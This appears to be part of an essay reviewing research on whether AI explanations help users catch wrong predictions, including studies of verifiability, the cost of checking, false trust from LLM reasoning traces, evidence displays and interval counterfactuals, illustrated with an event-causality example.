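Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems by Hoffman, who found that most gave only shallow explanations and did little to help users make sense of the AI. They propose instead that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. Users could then rely on its record, much as patients take a drug because it worked in trials, whether or not they know how it works. Afroogh and colleagues don't object to models that people can understand directly, and they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

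Their conceptual argument seems too strict. An explanation can be accurate about the part of a computation it covers, and researchers can partly test this by deleting words or changing facts. The results from users are a stronger reason for doubt, because the sleep specialists and the participants in the dropout study gave little sign that explanations had taught them when to disagree with the AI.

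Certification would solve part of the problem. After training on reasoning texts, only about 7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's "yes" answers on Causal-TimeBank would be correct. Telling an analyst this would do more to lower her trust to the right level than showing her a paragraph about each pair. But she still wouldn't know which 7% were correct, and the figure might not hold for her own documents, since ECI scores vary greatly with the choice of event pairs.

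The main argument for explanations despite these results is that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Afroogh and colleagues include helping people contest decisions among the aims of the explanations they criticise. They note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, established a "right to explanation" for decisions by algorithms.

Suppose an insurer uses a network to read damage reports, and refuses to pay a homeowner because the network predicts that poor maintenance, not a storm, caused her roof to collapse. She needs an explanation that is specific enough to dispute, rather than one that makes her trust the network. If the explanation were that the report mentions rotten beams, she could show that a builder had replaced the beams a year earlier.

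The kind of explanation she needs depends on what she is contesting. To dispute that poor maintenance caused the collapse, she needs the insurer's mechanism explanation and the evidence for it. That explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the network, because the insurer has to defend its conclusion however the network reached it. To show that the network treats reports from her neighbourhood unfairly, she needs a faithful model explanation. If the insurer gives her a plausible but unfaithful explanation about rotten beams, she could disprove it and the network would still output the same prediction.

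## Explanations that help a user catch a wrong prediction

A homeowner whose insurer has refused to pay has a strong reason to look for a mistake in the prediction. Most users won't look as hard, so an explanation has to make mistakes easy to find. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this quality *utility*, meaning that an explanation helps users reach their goal, such as a more accurate decision. An explanation can be plausible or faithful and still lack utility.

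Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. In their main example, a user who is told only that a maze has a way out must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. They also argue that it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful.

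Highlighting the text behind a prediction can help a user catch a mistake in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to check a prediction of where he was born, if the source is reliable. In a film review, the highlighted text may be praise for the special effects, which supports the answer "positive", even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A user who read only the highlights would miss the mistake.

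Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In all five tests where the explanation let users verify the answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this split is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

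If users can verify the answers, even an inaccurate AI is useful. In one example, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise decides for herself, her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain blind acceptance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. Suppose an AI picks the wrong exit from a maze 20% of the time, a wrong exit costs the user as much as 20 minutes' work, and solving the maze herself takes 10 minutes. Her average costs are:

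- 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes if she accepts every answer;
- 10 minutes if she solves every maze;
- 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes if she spends one minute checking the AI's route and solves the maze only when the route is wrong.

She loses the least time on average by checking. If a check took three minutes instead of one, she would lose 5 minutes on average by checking, and accepting every answer would be better. If the check still took three minutes but a wrong exit delayed her by 30 minutes instead of 20, checking would again be the better choice.

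Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 participants. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In the first experiment, half the participants saw only the suggestion and half also saw the route. Seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so their account only roughly predicted when explanations start to help. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers earned them more money.

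The mazes favoured explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly went through a wall. But an LLM's account of a false causal link may contain no flaw that a reader can see.

### Five ways to show the same answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't check the answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25, and each saw a different display:

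- the answer only;
- the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the full text R1 wrote before answering;
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote;
- the answer and an argument that it was right, which another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards;
- the answer and V3's arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define the false-trust rate as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table also gives the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that participants accepted. The published accuracies, shown here, differ slightly from those calculated from these shares.

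| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust and that only the two-sided display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The false-trust rate was highest with no explanation, and people told right answers from wrong ones as well with the trace as with the two-sided display (a gap of 21 points in each case).

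People accepted wrong answers only 4 percentage points more often with the one-sided argument than with the answer alone, and 7 points less often with the two-sided display. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so either result could easily be chance. The increase in right answers accepted is better supported, at about 14 points, or twice the standard error, for both the trace and the one-sided argument.

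The trace may have helped partly because it was hard to follow. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

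The one-sided argument gave participants less warning of wrong answers. They found it helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though V3 was arguing for an answer it had not produced.

Results also varied with how well participants knew the problem. Before seeing the AI's answer, they said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Each cell gives accuracy and then the false-trust rate, in percent.

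| Display | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 / 29.2 | 47.4 / 51.0 | 46.7 / 54.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6 / 33.3 | 61.7 / 41.3 | 58.9 / 43.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 / 21.4 | 51.8 / 44.9 | 57.0 / 48.1 |
| Argument for | 76.9 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 37.3 | 51.2 / 53.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 / 28.6 | 64.0 / 35.7 | 56.7 / 45.9 |

People who knew the solution were most accurate with no explanation, which makes sense if they could check the answer themselves. This group was probably small, because the researchers chose participants who would find the problems hard. The two-sided display did best among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among people who couldn't solve it, the trace did best on both measures, although Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided display for them.

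One of their examples suggests why arguments on both sides may not be enough. R1 had correctly solved an integral, and V3 had to argue against the answer. V3 listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of one half, but didn't find any in the solution. Readers would have to be able to do the integral themselves to see that these objections didn't apply. Otherwise, they would have two plausible-looking arguments and no way to choose between them.

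### Showing the evidence

Another option is to show users the material behind the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to use an AI that checked claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The AI's verdict was "false", and according to one of the documents, the claim misused a quotation. The original continued with the statement that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. Anyone who read that passage could check the verdict without knowing much about windmills.

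Each participant judged eight claims and could consult two evidence documents per claim. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's answer or do more research.

| Group | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
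| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups used the AI about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. Having the documents on the same screen probably made checking easier.

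Some users also seem to have relied on the explanations instead of reading all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

The study doesn't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because all three groups had it. Participants who chose "do more research" also didn't have to do any, whereas an analyst would. Some participants judged evidence by its appearance. The documents didn't name their sources, and a few people found documents with statistics more credible.

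### Citations and ranges

Showing whole documents is impractical when an analyst has hundreds of predictions to check, so an explanation could instead cite the relevant passage. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a quiz tournament between teams of experienced players. On some questions, a team first gave its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before choosing a final answer.

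Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI agreed with the players' own answer with 95% confidence, while another suggested a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly chose the second AI's answer because its explanation cited the wording of the question.

Gor and colleagues point out that their study can't establish cause, because they didn't vary the explanations experimentally. Better AI systems may simply have cited more clues. Teams were also drawn to superficial features such as quotations, which were a good predictor of whether a team would choose an explanation but not among the best predictors of whether the AI was right. How well an explanation was grounded in evidence predicted both the team's choice and whether the AI was right.

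An ECI system could easily check that a quoted passage occurs in the report, which would catch invented quotations. The check would not show whether the passage supports the causal link, and quotation marks alone may be enough to persuade a user.

Ranges can also make an explanation more informative. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested them with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI. A *point counterfactual* gives one change that would have altered the prediction, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher price for a house of 120 square metres. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range, such as any size from 115 to 140 square metres. Other groups saw importance scores or no explanation.

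Only participants with intervals made significantly better estimates than those with no explanation. They also chose the AI's estimate over their own more often, but not when some facts about the house were missing. Röber and colleagues call intervals superior to the other explanations, but the differences between explanation types weren't significant. Participants with intervals were no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. The AI usually made smaller errors than the participants, so relying on it more was generally a good policy. The results don't show whether intervals helped anyone notice a bad prediction.

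Showing the range of inputs for which a network gives the same answer might help a user catch a wrong causal prediction. For instance, the range could show that the network would answer "yes" whether the earthquake had flattened seven villages or a single empty shed. The user would then know that the "yes" was almost no evidence of what had happened in the villages. Röber and colleagues didn't test anything like this, but it suggests that Fok and Weld dismiss faithfulness too quickly, because a faithful account of what the network ignores can give a user reason not to rely on an answer she can't verify.

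### Making the user decide first

Better explanations don't help people who don't read them, so some researchers change the procedure, for example by asking users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait for it. They call this *cognitive forcing*. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), as summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing made participants accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose by customer satisfaction would probably choose a worse design.

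People who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion can still make a bad final decision. Participants in the dropout study also decided first, but they often switched to wrong suggestions. In the quiz, when one of the AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

The extra work is particularly heavy in ECI, because an analyst who judged every pair of events in a report before seeing the network's answers would have done the whole job herself. It would make more sense to ask for her judgement on a sample of pairs, or only on those where a mistake would have serious consequences.

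### The earthquake in four forms

The table shows how a system could present its "yes" for the Iranian villages. It is an illustration, not a tested result.

| Form | What the user sees | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Yes. | Nothing, unless she judges the link herself |
| Fluent mechanism | Yes. The houses collapsed and crushed the people inside. | Whether collapsing houses can kill people, which she already knows |
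| Quoted passage with a named step | Yes. The report mentions "flattening seven villages and killing 10 people". It does not state that the ten were in the houses; this is an assumption. | Whether the quotation is accurate, and whether other reports place the victims in the houses |
| Case for and against | For: collapsing houses often kill the people inside. Against: the earthquake may have killed the ten in another way, such as a landslide. | Whether other reports mention a landslide or deaths outside the villages |

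The fluent mechanism gives the analyst hardly anything more to check than the bare verdict does. The quoted passage is more useful because it comes with the missing step. She can ask where these people were when they died, rather than whether the flattening killed them, and she might find the answer within a minute in a rescue worker's account. If she finds no such account, she at least knows that the "yes" depends on an assumption.

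The case for and against gives her a rival explanation to look for that she might not have thought of. But an LLM can write a case against almost any causal link, true or false, so without evidence for the landslide she has only a reason to hesitate. The last two forms of explanation would work well together, with a quotation supporting each side where one exists.

A failed check wouldn't prove the prediction wrong either. Fok and Weld note that a maze may still have a way out even if a proposed route goes through a wall. Similarly, if the analyst learned that the victims were outdoors, the stated step would be false, but falling walls might still have killed them in the street. The display should also show what the system counts as a cause.

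### What the user has to know already

Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. The others must share the same terms, have enough information, and know enough to recognise a correct solution. The person with the answer needs the time, ability and motivation to demonstrate it. A good display can supply information and define its terms, but it can't ensure the user will recognise a correct mechanism.

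Almost everyone knows enough to check an explanation about falling houses, but some explanations require specialist knowledge. For example, a report might say that a cleaner mixed two products and three people fell ill. An LLM answers that the mixing caused the illness, quotes the passage that names the products, and adds a step the report leaves out, a reaction that releases chlorine gas. Bleach and an acidic descaler do react this way, but many other pairs of products don't. A user who knows no chemistry can confirm the quotation but not the reaction. If she asks the LLM to explain the chemistry, she gets another explanation that she can't check.

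The participants who couldn't solve the exam problems were in this position. Even with the display that worked best for them, they judged only 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. No form of checking is easy for such users, and they would do better to ask a chemist or find out how often the system has been right about similar cases.
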